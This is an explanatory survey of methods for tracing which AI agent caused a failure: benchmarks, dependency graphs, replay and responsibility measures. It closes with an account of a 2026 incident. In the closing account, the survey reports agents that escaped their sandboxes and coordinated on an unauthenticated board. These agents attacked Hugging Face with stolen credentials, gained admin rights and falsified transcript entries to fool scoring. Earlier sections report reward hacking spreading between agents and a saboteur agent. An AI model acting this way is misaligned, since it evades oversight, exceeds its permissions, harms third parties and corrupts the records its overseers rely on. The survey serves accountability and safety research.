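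These tasks require a working agent, so they can't identify the author of an old report. They would be more useful for checking whether a vendor still supplies the model it promised. When the company in the earlier example replaces Reviewer's model on Wednesday, a similar set of tasks for invoice agents might reveal the change. The set would need its own reference samples, made with the company's harness.

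An investigator needs help from the company that hosts the model to trace an agent's behaviour to the account behind it. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, propose placing a distinctive piece of text, called a canary, where a suspicious agent will read it. If an unknown agent keeps emailing the supplier about changed bank details, an authorised investigator could reply with an invented reference code. The host would then search its logs from a narrow period for the code and find the session and account that received it. Chocron and colleagues also hide the signal in content the agent needs for its task, such as the topic and tone of a phone call, in case the operator filters out such codes. A canary can identify a single session, which no fingerprint in these studies does. But the method works only if the agent is still running, the model's host keeps logs,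 and the investigator knows which host to ask or can ask them all.

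## Working out which agent caused a failure

Failure attribution means establishing which agent, at which step, caused a system to fail. The cause can remain unclear even when an auditor knows which agent wrote each message and took each action. A conventional program often stops with an error message at the point where it goes wrong, but an agent can fail silently, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out, and the effects of an early bad decision may not be visible until many steps later.

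### Two definitions of the responsible step

Researchers define the responsible step in two main ways. Under the first definition, it is the earliest error whose correction would have reversed the failure. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, express this as a formula. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ(i) be the run that would have followed if the agent at step i had acted correctly. The responsible step is then

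```
i* = min { i : Z(τ(i)) = 0 }
```

and the responsible agent is the one that acted at step i*.

Under the second definition, the responsible step is the first one at which failure becomes inevitable. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, add that a mistake remains recoverable as long as a later agent has the job of catching it. If one agent invents a fact and a verifier two steps later should have noticed but didn't, they attribute the failure to the verifier.

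In the invoice case, Reader copied the account number accurately, so the first definition identifies Matcher at step 3, assuming that Reviewer would have acted on a reported mismatch. If Reader had also been responsible for flagging changes in a supplier's bank details and had failed to do so, the first definition would identify Reader at step 2. The second definition identifies Reviewer at step 4 in both versions, provided that Payer obeys every approval, because Reviewer was the last agent responsible for checking that could have stopped the payment. If Payer's role had also included a check, the second definition would identify Payer at step 5.

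The first definition is more useful for finding where the trouble began, and the second for finding which safeguard failed last. Both depend on what would have happened if an agent had acted differently, which no log records, and the second also depends on what each agent's role required. Even experts with full records disagree. Before discussing their answers, Chen and colleagues' annotators scored 0.72 for agreement on which agent was responsible and 0.64 on which step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

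When no single correction would have been enough, *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) selects the step whose correction would have reduced the failure most. In one example, three agents had to find the character missing from a program in the obscure programming language Unlambda. A web-searching agent returned incomplete definitions at step 8, the orchestrator passed them on unchecked at step 9, and an assistant invented a solution from them at step 12. The team answered "k", but the missing character was a backtick. Correcting step 8 or step 9 would have helped but not fully fixed the answer, so Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to the assistant at step 12.

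### Who&When and its missing inputs

Failure attribution is a young field, and Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, found no earlier survey that treated it systematically. Most studies test their methods on Who&When (Shaokun Zhang and others, 2025), the benchmark from the previous section. It contains 184 logs of failed runs, and for each one experts recorded which agent and which step caused the failure, and why. The 126 logs from teams that software assembled automatically average about nine steps, while the 58 from Magentic-One, a team that people designed, average about 52.

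Zhang and others tested three ways of using a language model as a judge. In "all-at-once", the model reads the whole log and picks out an agent and a step. In "step-by-step", it reads one step at a time and stops when it finds the decisive mistake. In "binary search", it picks the half of the log that contains the mistake, then repeats this with that half. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the best results identified the agent correctly 53.5% of the time and the step 14.2% of the time, and some methods did worse than random guessing.

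Failures are hard to trace partly because the logs contain what the agents wrote but not what they received. Chen and colleagues found that in at least 21% of the cases, a developer could not reliably identify the cause from such a log. In the invoice case, the log would show that Reviewer approved the payment but not whether Reviewer had received Matcher's message.

Chen and colleagues built TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs from three systems. It includes every agent's inputs, a description of each system and the software needed to rerun it. An AI investigator that could search these records and was given the correct answer to the task named the right agent in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. Without the inputs and the description, its scores fell to 54% and 17%. Removing the inputs alone reduced the step score to 19%, so they accounted for most of that drop. An operator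 that wants to find the causes of failures later should therefore store its agents' inputs as well as their outputs.

### Tracing errors through a dependency graph

A log lists steps in order of time, but the step just before a failure may have had nothing to do with it. A dependency graph shows instead which steps used information from which others. Liao and colleagues' method, EMFA, builds and uses one as follows:

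1. It finds the step at which the failure became visible, such as a wrong final answer.
2. A language model draws an arrow from each step that produced a piece of information to the steps that used it.
3. The method follows the arrows back from the failure. It then works forward again and labels each step according to whether it introduced an error, passed one on, changed it or corrected it.
4. Separately, it looks for loops in which agents kept repeating themselves without progress.
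5. It selects up to four candidate steps, and a model judges for each one whether a minimal repair would have prevented the failure.

In the invoice case, arrows would run from Reader's account number to Reviewer's approval and Payer's order. Matcher might have no arrow, because it contributed nothing. EMFA also checks for required actions that an agent left out, so it might still find Matcher.

On Who&When, EMFA named the right agent in 74.1% of the logs from the human-designed team and 66.7% of those from the automatically assembled teams. It found the right step in 32.8% and 50.0%, respectively. EMFA was not given the correct answers to the tasks, which is realistic because an investigator may not have them either. These results used GPT-4o, an old model. With three newer open-weight models, EMFA found the right step in only about 40% of the logs from the automatically assembled teams,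 perhaps because Liao and colleagues had developed the method with GPT-4o.

Wang and colleagues' DCFA also builds a dependency graph. For each neighbour of the most suspicious step, it then estimates how much closer to the correct answer the team would have come if that neighbour had been right. Its best step-level scores were 24.1% for the human-designed team and 53.2% for the others. It takes about five minutes per log, compared with 15 seconds for a judge that reads the log once.

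### Running the system again

EMFA and DCFA rely on a model's judgment of what would have happened if the suspected step had been corrected. Counterfactual replay tests the correction by restarting the system from that step with the corrected action and observing the result. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues for this approach and proposes a reporting standard.

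On TraceElephant, replay raised step accuracy only from 30.3% to 33.3% and agent accuracy from 65.9% to 66.7%. The investigator first proposed candidates from the log and then used replay to check them, so replay could rule out wrong candidates but was less likely to find a cause the investigator had overlooked. Replay also requires a copy of everything the agents worked with. The invoice company could rerun Matcher and Reviewer on the same files, but it would need a simulated bank for Payer. A model may also act differently each time, so one successful rerun could be luck.

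### Training a model to find the fault

A tracer can be trained on failed runs whose causes are already known. In *ASCon*, Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on 3,208 runs from TracerTraj, a dataset that includes runs with deliberately inserted faults. For each step, the network combines the step's text, what came before and after it, and a profile of the acting agent built from all of that agent's steps. It then gives every agent and every step a probability of being at fault.

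On 790 new runs from the same dataset, ASCon identified the right agent 81.0% of the time and the right step 63.3% of the time. The best earlier tracer, StepFinder, scored 75.2% and 52.7%. When Jiang and colleagues applied ASCon to Who&When without retraining it, its scores fell to 45.7% and 20.1%. Part of what it learned seems specific to faults in TracerTraj, so a company that wanted its own tracer would probably need many of its own failed runs with known causes.

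ASCon was more useful on Who&When as an aid to another model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro found the right step in 22.3% of cases from the logs alone, and in 43.5% when it also received ASCon's probabilities. With those probabilities, it found the right agent in 67.4% of cases.

### Asking the agents themselves

The agents that did the work can also investigate a failure. In *POIROT*, Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026) have a model list every component where the failure could have started, including equipment and people. Each agent reviews its own part of the log, writes a private report on its own conduct and the others', and votes on who was at fault. In the full version, the agents also read one another's reports and question each other before voting.

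On 121 Who&When logs, the full version running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash identified the right agent in 57.9% of cases, compared with 30.6% for a single judge using the same model. The improvement looks larger than it is, because these teams had only two to four agents and random guessing would be right about 36% of the time. The vote count also always named exactly one agent, which matched the true number in this test, whereas the judge could name several or none. The method is not designed to identify the step responsible for the failure.

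Private voting worked better than discussion. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues inserted faults into a system of twelve stock-trading agents. With DeepSeek, the agents identified the faulty agent in about 85% of runs when they voted without seeing one another's reports, but in only 36% when they read the reports first. In these runs, the data of one agent, the Fundamentals Analyst, contained a conspicuous but harmless oddity. Most reports mentioned it, and agents that had read them added the analyst to their votes. Cross-examination only partly restored accuracy. If the invoice company tried this method, it should question Matcher and Reviewer separately.

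The method has a more serious weakness against deliberate sabotage. One inserted fault was a "Bull Researcher" that appeared to argue for an investment while undermining the case for it. The full version of the method identified this agent in 3 of 51 runs.

### Comparing the scores

The table gives the main results from 2026. "Who&When (designed)" means the 58 logs from Magentic-One, and "Who&When (assembled)" means the 126 logs from the automatically assembled teams.

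| Study | What the method received | Benchmark | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | Agents' outputs | Who&When (designed) | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Liao and colleagues | Agents' outputs | Who&When (assembled) | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | Agents' outputs and the correct answer | Who&When (designed) | not reported | 24.1% |
| Wang and colleagues | Agents' outputs and the correct answer | Who&When (assembled) | not reported | 53.2% |
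| Chen and colleagues | Full records, the correct answer and replay | TraceElephant | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Jiang and colleagues, tracer alone | Run logs, after training on the same dataset | TracerTraj | 81.0% | 63.3% |
| Jiang and colleagues, tracer alone | Agents' outputs, no retraining | Who&When (all) | 45.7% | 20.1% |
| Jiang and colleagues, tracer with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Agents' outputs, no retraining | Who&When (all) | 67.4% | 43.5% |
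| Dellibarda Varela and colleagues | Each agent's view of the log | 121 logs from Who&When (assembled) | 57.9% | not attempted |

Few of these figures are directly comparable. TraceElephant uses the second definition of the responsible step and Who&When uses the first, so a method that always named the earliest error would score well on one and badly on the other. Scores also depend on whether the investigator has the correct answer. On TraceElephant, step accuracy without replay fell from 30.3% to 26.1% when the investigator didn't have the answer. DCFA's 53.2% therefore doesn't show that it is better than EMFA, which scored 50.0% without the answer.

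The closest results are those of EMFA and of ASCon combined with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which are nearly equal. Over all 184 logs, EMFA's results work out at 69.0% for the agent and 44.6% for the step. Small differences mean little on a benchmark of this size. For example, EMFA's lead of 3.45 percentage points over the previous best step-level score for the human-designed team is a difference of two logs out of 58.

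The judging model can matter more than the method. In Liao and colleagues' comparison, which takes some figures from earlier papers, binary search found the right step in about 14% of all Who&When logs. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, ran binary search with Qwen2.5-72B and found the right step in 33.7%. A new method may therefore look much better than an old one partly because the old one was tested with a weaker model.

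On present evidence, a good method should identify the right agent about two-thirds of the time and the right step between a third and a half of the time. That is accurate enough to help an investigator decide where to look first, but too unreliable to blame an agent without further checks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends keeping humans involved.

### When two agents share the responsibility

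In Who&When, experts blamed one agent per log, but the forged invoice got through because two checks failed. Du and Chen found that in 58.7% of the logs, an agent whose role included checking or coordination stayed silent through the decisive error, and the experts blamed a different agent.

Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a measure for such cases in 2004. For each agent, let k be the smallest number of other failures that someone would have to correct before correcting this agent's failure would change the outcome. The agent's degree of responsibility is

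```
1 / (k + 1)
```

In the invoice case, the loss required both Matcher and Reviewer to fail. Correcting either one would have stopped the payment, so k is 0 and the degree is 1 for each of them. If the company had instead allowed either agent to release a payment alone, and both had wrongly released this one, correcting Matcher alone would have changed nothing, because Reviewer would still have released the money. Matcher's behaviour would determine the outcome only after Reviewer's was corrected, and vice versa, so k is 1 and the degree is 1/2 for each agent.

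The Shapley value, from game theory, divides the loss instead. To calculate it, one imagines the failures happening one at a time in every possible order, assigns the whole loss in each order to the failure that brings it about, and takes the average. That is the second failure if both are necessary, and the first if either is sufficient. Each agent's failure comes first in one of the two orders and second in the other, so each agent gets 1/2 in both cases.

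The third row of the table adds a second reviewer. In this case, the loss occurs only if Matcher and at least one reviewer fail, and all three fail.

| What the loss requires | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value | €4,800 divided by Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Matcher and Reviewer fail | 1 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 | €2,400 each |
| Either fails (both did) | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 | €2,400 each |
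| Matcher and at least one of two reviewers fail (all did) | Matcher 1, each reviewer 1/2 | Matcher 2/3, each reviewer 1/6 | Matcher €3,200, each reviewer €800 |

The degree of responsibility helps find where one correction would have been enough. In the first row, the company could have prevented the loss by fixing either agent, while in the second it would have had to fix both. The Shapley value doesn't reflect this difference. But Shapley values add up to 1, which makes them suitable for splitting a fixed sum among parties that have agreed to pay according to causal contribution. Degrees of responsibility can't be used this way because they need not add up to 1.

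Neither measure depends on whether an agent did anything wrong. If the analysis includes Payer's transfer, Payer also has a degree of 1, because the money would not have left without that transfer. The Shapley value then assigns a third of the loss to each of the three agents.

### Separating cause from breach of duty

Du and Chen's Audita addresses this by reporting cause and duty separately. While the agents work, each one signs its messages, lists the earlier messages it acted on and states the effect it intends. The system stores these messages in a tamper-evident log. After a loss, it does the following:

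1. It discards messages whose intended effect never reached the outcome, such as an order that the bank rejected.
2. It calculates a degree of responsibility for the rest. A required action that no agent took, such as Matcher's comparison, also counts as a possible cause.
3. It reruns the incident with each supposed cause removed, and reports the cause only if the risk of the loss falls.
4. For each agent, it reports which duties applied, whether the agent breached them, its degree of responsibility and the harm.

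For the forged invoice, the report would show that Matcher and Reviewer each breached a duty and had a degree of 1. It would list Payer as a cause without a breach. Audita also has the label "conduit" for an agent that faithfully passed on what it received, which describes Reader well.

Du and Chen tested Audita on teams solving school mathematics problems, in which an aggregator had to combine answers from several solvers. In 138 of 145 failures, a solver and the aggregator shared responsibility, so a method that named only one agent would have missed the other. Audita's average error in estimating degrees of responsibility was 0.159 without access to the correct answers, compared with 0.223 for the Shapley value and 0.589 for a language model acting as judge. However, Du and Chen calculated the true values from their own definition of responsibility, which takes duties into account. The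 comparison shows that Audita measures this kind of responsibility more accurately than methods designed for something else, but it doesn't show that this is the right kind to measure.

In 300 simulated accidents that were nobody's fault, Audita found no agent at fault. The language-model judges selected a culprit in every run, even though the prompt allowed "NONE" as an answer. An auditor should therefore not treat a language model's choice of culprit as evidence that any agent was at fault.

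Separating duty from cause also protects agents against a type of framing. In 600 simulated incidents, an attacker with a valid key arranged events so that a rule-following agent became a genuine cause of the harm. The framed agent's degree of responsibility was 1 every time, but Audita never found it in breach.

These protections hold only if investigators can rerun the system exactly, agents influence one another only through recorded messages, and nobody steals a key. Many companies use models hosted elsewhere, which they can't rerun exactly, so Audita's results become statistical estimates. On Who&When's logs, which nobody can rerun, a reduced version of Audita identified the right agent in 40.8% of cases. Three ordinary judging procedures that used the same model scored 41.3%, 41.8% and 51.1%.

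### Causes outside the acting agent

An agent may make a mistake for reasons that have little to do with the agent itself. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* cites a study of more than 1,600 runs in which poor coordination and faulty system design caused as much harm as errors by individual models. The diffusion of responsibility in the teams that Srinivasan and colleagues studied is one example. An investigator whose method can only choose among agents will blame one of them for a fault in the design.

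In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), agents had to write code and submit it to a set of tests, one of which was faulty. An honest agent could report the faulty test or accept that correct code would fail it. Writing code just to pass the faulty test was cheating, which the instructions forbade. Among agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 33% of agents in teams (133 of 408) in the first round, before they had any teammates' work to copy.

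Vaid traced the difference to one sentence that the teams had received, rather than to working in a team. The sentence said that the system would accept any code that passed the tests the agents could see. When agents working alone received the same sentence and an empty record of other agents' work, they cheated in 30 of 68 cases (44%).

Vaid also reports that cheating spread from agent to agent. From the second round on, agents could read a shared file of their teammates' earlier code. The file marked code that had passed the tests as accepted, so a teammate's successful cheat would have looked like approved work.

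Suppose Matcher skipped its comparison because it had seen the system accept another agent's skipped check. The log would correctly show that Matcher did not do its job, but replacing Matcher would probably achieve little, because its replacement would see the same example. To find the cause, the company would have to run Matcher with and without the example and compare the results, much as Vaid did with the sentence about acceptance.

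An investigation can also overlook people and equipment as causes of a failure. In a simulated children's rehabilitation clinic, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues inserted faults such as a false sensor reading and a parent who pressed the team to exceed the safe number of sessions. With the two open-weight models, the full version of their method correctly identified the faulty components in only 5 of 100 runs that involved the parent, compared with 31 of 50 with DeepSeek. The agents made these errors even though their list of possible causes included the parent.

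### One action, several questions

The methods so far look for the cause of a failure, but an auditor may want to know several things about one action. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) therefore makes the auditor's question part of the input. In its example, a customer-service agent cancels a flight booking. The answer to why the agent was allowed to cancel it is in the airline's policy, and the answer to where the booking number came from is in the customer's first message.

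The account number for the €4,800 transfer came from the forged invoice, which entered the conversation through Reader. The permission came from the finance officer's request. The source of the failure is Matcher or Reviewer, depending on the definition used. A method that returned only the "most important" earlier step would correctly identify at most one of these three sources.

Liu and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,396 questions about the policy behind an action, the origin of a detail, the spread of a failure and the source of unsafe behaviour. Their method uses three small open-weight models, none of which has to be the model that acted. Each measures how strongly each earlier step affects the choice between the real action and an alternative that leaves out the part being asked about. It also considers how relevant each step is to the question. If the three models disagree about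 the source, another model chooses among their leading candidates.

This method found the right source for 64.5% of the test questions, compared with 60.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the larger models Liu and colleagues tested. Newer models might do better. More important for an audit, when they kept the action the same and asked about a different aspect of it, the method's ranking moved towards the source of the new answer. The method works from the visible record and can't show what happened inside the model that acted. If the origin of the account number is missing from the record, the method will still point to some earlier step.

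### Who should pay and what to repair

Knowing what caused the failure does not settle who should bear the €4,800. Payer was a cause but did its job. Matcher failed to compare the numbers, but whether its vendor owes anything depends on what the vendor had promised and on the law, which a later section covers. The dispute is often about the standard of duty. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts of their incidents the same and changed only the standard, the finding of culpability changed in 69.8% of the incidents. The invoice company and Matcher's vendor could therefore agree on every entry in the log and still disagree about who was at fault. Du and Chen describe Audita's verdict as evidence for courts and insurers, not as a division of legal liability. Wang and colleagues also warn against using DCFA to judge accountability automatically.

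Even when the company knows the cause, the best place for a new safeguard may be an agent that made no mistake. The digit-by-digit comparison program suggested earlier could run in Payer's harness just before each transfer, where it would have stopped this payment whatever Matcher and Reviewer had done. If the company corrected only Matcher, it would still be exposed the next time Matcher missed a forgery and Reviewer approved without looking. If Matcher skipped the check because of a badly written instruction, the company should first change the instruction, then rerun the invoice to see whether Matcher makes the comparison.

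## Attribution in the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Hundreds of agents took part, nearly all instances of the same two models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of which agent did what. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free computing credit. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

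The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a program through a specified flaw. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them, each in its own sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it from the other agents and the internet. Some tasks were impossible, and agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat. They discovered they could leave messages for one another on Artifactory, a server that supplied all of them with software. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

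### A board that checked no names

An agent posted a message by creating a folder whose name was the message. Any handle the agent gave was part of the same text, and the server did not check it. One agent noted the problem in its reasoning: "Shared board unauthenticated, names can be posted by anyone."

The server's login system did not help identify the agents either. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, many of its research agents had used a single shared credential for Artifactory, much like the invoice company's "finance-bot". Agents exploited that credential in June to gain administrator rights, and OpenAI removed it from new work in early July. Within days, agents found another way to post, which *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes as requiring no login.

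Agents chose their own handles, often based on their tasks. The agent that started the board called itself PHASEONE10841. About ten hours later, a second agent with the same task arrived and picked a different ending for its name so that others could tell the two apart. Agents called 23619B, 23619E and 23619F probably shared a task as well. Such handles revealed more about the task than about the instance. The investigators, Wijk and colleagues, at first took "PHASEONE" for a phase of a project and realised only on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

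Agents nevertheless acted on these names. PHASEONE10841 passed its notes to the second agent, which then sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that led back to it. These delegation chains started with an agent, not a principal, and OpenAI had authorised none of them.

Agents also posted HOLD and VETO messages to stop one another. In one case, an agent asked the board whether to email the owner of a private dataset for access. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first one complied. Any agent on the board could have posted that veto, or an approval, under the same handle.

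On the morning of 13 July, an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as another agent and set off an unwanted response, blaming "handle confusion". Wijk and colleagues conclude that a handle usually referred to one consistent agent, with occasional mix-ups. They became confident of this only after they had transcripts for nearly all the agents on the board.

An agent could also fail to recognise its own messages. Some agents' environments crashed and restarted from an earlier state, which erased those agents' recent memory but left their messages on the board. One agent found messages it had written but did not remember sending.

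### Nineteen keys and no registry

About half an hour after the accidental impersonation, an agent with the handle CDA23 posted a public key and announced that future "go" messages would need a signature. Within two and a half hours, nineteen handles had posted public keys, and by the end of the day they had signed 429 messages. CDA23 signed 90 of these, and three other handles signed one each. The total is less than 1% of the non-file messages in the investigation period, but signing began only on the last day, when most of the agents had already stopped running.

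Each agent generated a key pair, posted the public key next to its handle and signed its important messages at the end. These signatures proved continuity, because any two messages that passed the check against CDA23's key were signed with the same private key. Another agent could copy the handle but not the signature, so the scheme addressed the kind of mix-up that had prompted it.

The signatures did not prove origin, because nobody had vouched for the link between a key and an agent. As Wijk and colleagues point out, there was no root of trust beyond the first claim to a name. If an impostor had been the first to post a key as CDA23, the impostor's messages would have passed every check and the real CDA23's would have failed. The real agent could have objected only on the same board, under a name that anyone could use.

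The investigators faced this limit. They had the first public key and could check the messages signed with it, but they did not locate the agent that had set up the scheme. It was missing from their first set of transcripts, and they ran out of time to look for it in the larger set. To connect a key to an instance, OpenAI would have had to issue the keys itself when it started the agents and record which agent received each one.

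A valid signature gave the signer no authority either. Wijk and colleagues believe that CDA23 designed the scheme largely so that agents could prove who was telling them to stop or go ahead. But CDA23 had taken on the role of coordinator without OpenAI's authorization.

Signatures also help only if someone checks them. One agent verified the first signed message and two later ones, then posted that it had done so. Another considered whether to verify a signature, noted that the message looked as if an agent called FreshX had signed it, and decided to run the script. It then reported that it had acted "per SIGNED" authorisation, apparently without checking. One case doesn't show how often this happened, but it shows why an auditor should look for a verification result from the software that performs the check. An agent's statement that an order was signed may mean only that the order ended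 with a signature-like string.

### Tracing messages back to agents

The investigators attributed messages by searching the agents' transcripts for the action that had posted each one, rather than relying on handles or signatures. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's reasoning and actions, and a copy of the board with about 1.2 million entries. Most of the entries were fragments of files. After reassembly, the entries came to about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages. Searching the transcripts would identify the agent that wrote a message even if it had posted under another agent's name.

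Tracing a message to its author works only if the author's transcript is in the collection. Wijk and colleagues began with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. In a random sample of messages, they found 15 about Hugging Face but could trace only three to an author. A more detailed search by OpenAI found three more. OpenAI then repeated the test with about 300 messages and traced a quarter of them. The first collection therefore lacked most of the activity behind the attack, though this was not obvious from the transcripts it contained.

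For the third visit, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler rule, which was to include every agent whose transcript mentioned the board during the relevant week. Wijk and colleagues then traced a new random sample of 100 messages, leaving out files:

- For 93 messages, they found the exact action that had posted the message.
- For six, they found the likely author but not the action, for example because the transcript ended too early or a restart had erased part of it.
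- For one, they found no author.

They estimate from this that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of activity on the board, but that the dataset captured only a bit over 90% of all activity there. The second figure is lower because some of these agents' actions are missing from the dataset. This is consistent with a separate estimate that restarts had erased 3–4% of the agents' activity.

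With a sample of 100, finding the author of 99 messages is, by a standard calculation, compatible with a true share as low as about 95%, and finding the action for 93 is compatible with one between about 86% and 97%. The test also gives every message equal weight, although a single missing one could contain a crucial order. It covers only the main board, but agents also communicated through other parts of Artifactory and through outside services, which the investigators believe accounted for a small minority of the relevant messages.

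The copy of the board could have been incomplete. OpenAI made it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the machines that ran Artifactory. Wijk and colleagues found attempts to edit or delete messages but no successful ones, and consider significant changes unlikely. They cannot rule them out, partly because they had no transcripts from the agents' final break-in on 19 July. They could have checked for changes if there had been a tamper-evident log and an outsider had held its latest hash.

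### Missing times and unreliable analysts

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each agent but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told the investigators that it could not reconstruct the missing times in the time available. The investigators therefore looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for instance by checking the date on its computer, and estimated the times in between.

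The method was tested by hiding about 139,000 known times one by one and estimating each from its neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. Known times tend to cluster, so the test does little to show how accurate the estimates are in long stretches without any.

Such errors hardly matter for a history of a five-day attack, but they would matter in the invoice case, where Reviewer's approval comes 23 seconds before Payer's transfer in the log. About one estimate in ten was wrong by a minute or more, so an auditor with reconstructed times could not be sure that the approval came first.

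Most of the transcripts were also far too long to read. Many ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of findings. These AI analysts made mistakes that the humans did not notice for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One summary did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively when it used stolen credentials to submit code under a harmless description.

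GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models behind the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. Wijk and colleagues did not notice it lying in its analysis, but they are not confident they would have noticed if it had lied. A company that uses copies of Reviewer to investigate Reviewer would have the same problem.

The AI analysts' errors affect some conclusions more than others. When an analyst claims that a particular action posted a particular message, a person can check the claim by comparing the two texts. Analysts are more likely to miss a match, as they did in the first sample, than to report a false one. Missed matches would make the coverage look worse than it was. An analyst's explanation of why an agent joined the attack is much harder to check. The investigators asked the analysts to explain this for 100 agents and did not have time to inspect the answers carefully.

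### When agents falsify their own records

Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. Those that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests and easy to spot, and the agents' stated aim was to mislead the benchmark's automatic scoring, not human investigators. More careful falsification might have escaped notice.

A harness's records are therefore better evidence than an agent's own account only if the agent can't interfere with the recording. A hash chain would not have exposed these entries, because they were already false when recorded.

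An independent record helps investigators check whether transcripts are complete. The board was stored separately from the transcripts, so if agents had hidden many of their posts, the investigators would have found many messages with no matching action in the transcripts. They found few. They had no such check on actions that left no trace on the board or on anyone else's systems.

OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. But OpenAI also supplied the transcripts in which Wijk and colleagues found false entries. The two accounts may refer to different logs, but the difference is not explained in either report, and Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report when they finished their own. A court or an insurer would want to know which system had produced each record and whether the agents could access it.

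The investigators could not question the main model either, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. That was a sensible way to contain the model, but it also prevented the investigators from rerunning any part of the attack to test a suspected cause.

### How Hugging Face learned whose agents they were

Hugging Face had to investigate without the board or the transcripts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents but named no operator and said the company did not know which model the system used. To examine more than 17,000 recorded events, staff first tried commercial AI models, but safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. They then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own computers and reconstructed the timeline in hours.

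The events did not lead directly to OpenAI because the agents had used other people's credentials and computers. They had found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed on the internet and taken over a computing environment belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. A log of this traffic would point to the users or to Modal's customer.

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July, is a technical account of the attack. Schneier (2026) quotes its summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face's staff recovered some of the agents' logs from the Modal customer's environment and matched them to their own platform's logs. This let them reconstruct about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July. The agents had full control of the environment and could have altered the logs there, so the match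 with Hugging Face's own records makes the reconstruction more credible.

Even so, what could be learned from outside was limited. The summary refers to "the agent" throughout, while Wijk and colleagues counted about 700. The motive it gives, to steal the solutions to the agent's test, is an inference. According to the AI analysts who read the agents' reasoning, about 60% of a sample of 100 mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked, and roughly 30% mainly wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts. These categories overlap, but Hugging Face could not have distinguished the motives from its logs alone.

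The two companies identified the attackers by comparing notes. The dates in the table come mainly from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in July | Event | What the companies knew |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents | Hugging Face knew of an intruder |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack | The intruder was a system of AI agents of unknown origin |
| 17 | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether the attack affected its data | Neither company had connected the attack to OpenAI's agents |
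| 19 | An alert leads OpenAI to agents attacking its own systems | OpenAI knew about its agents but saw no link to Hugging Face |
| 20 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face about credentials in the agents' files | The evidence from the two investigations matched |
| 21 | OpenAI discloses its agents' role | The public knew whose agents they were |

On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored in an account at an outside company. When it asked Hugging Face to cancel them, it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two because of the attack. Willison identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face had also found the same outside account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

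The Hugging Face credentials alone would have been weak evidence, because the agents had found some of them in public, where another attacker could have found them too. OpenAI treated the match as a sign that the two companies might be investigating the same incident. The account and the server name made the link much stronger, because an unrelated attacker would have had little reason to use both.

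None of this evidence proved identity the way signed web requests do. Such signatures would probably not have helped, because these agents were not supposed to reach the internet, and OpenAI had no reason to set up signing for traffic it believed it had blocked.

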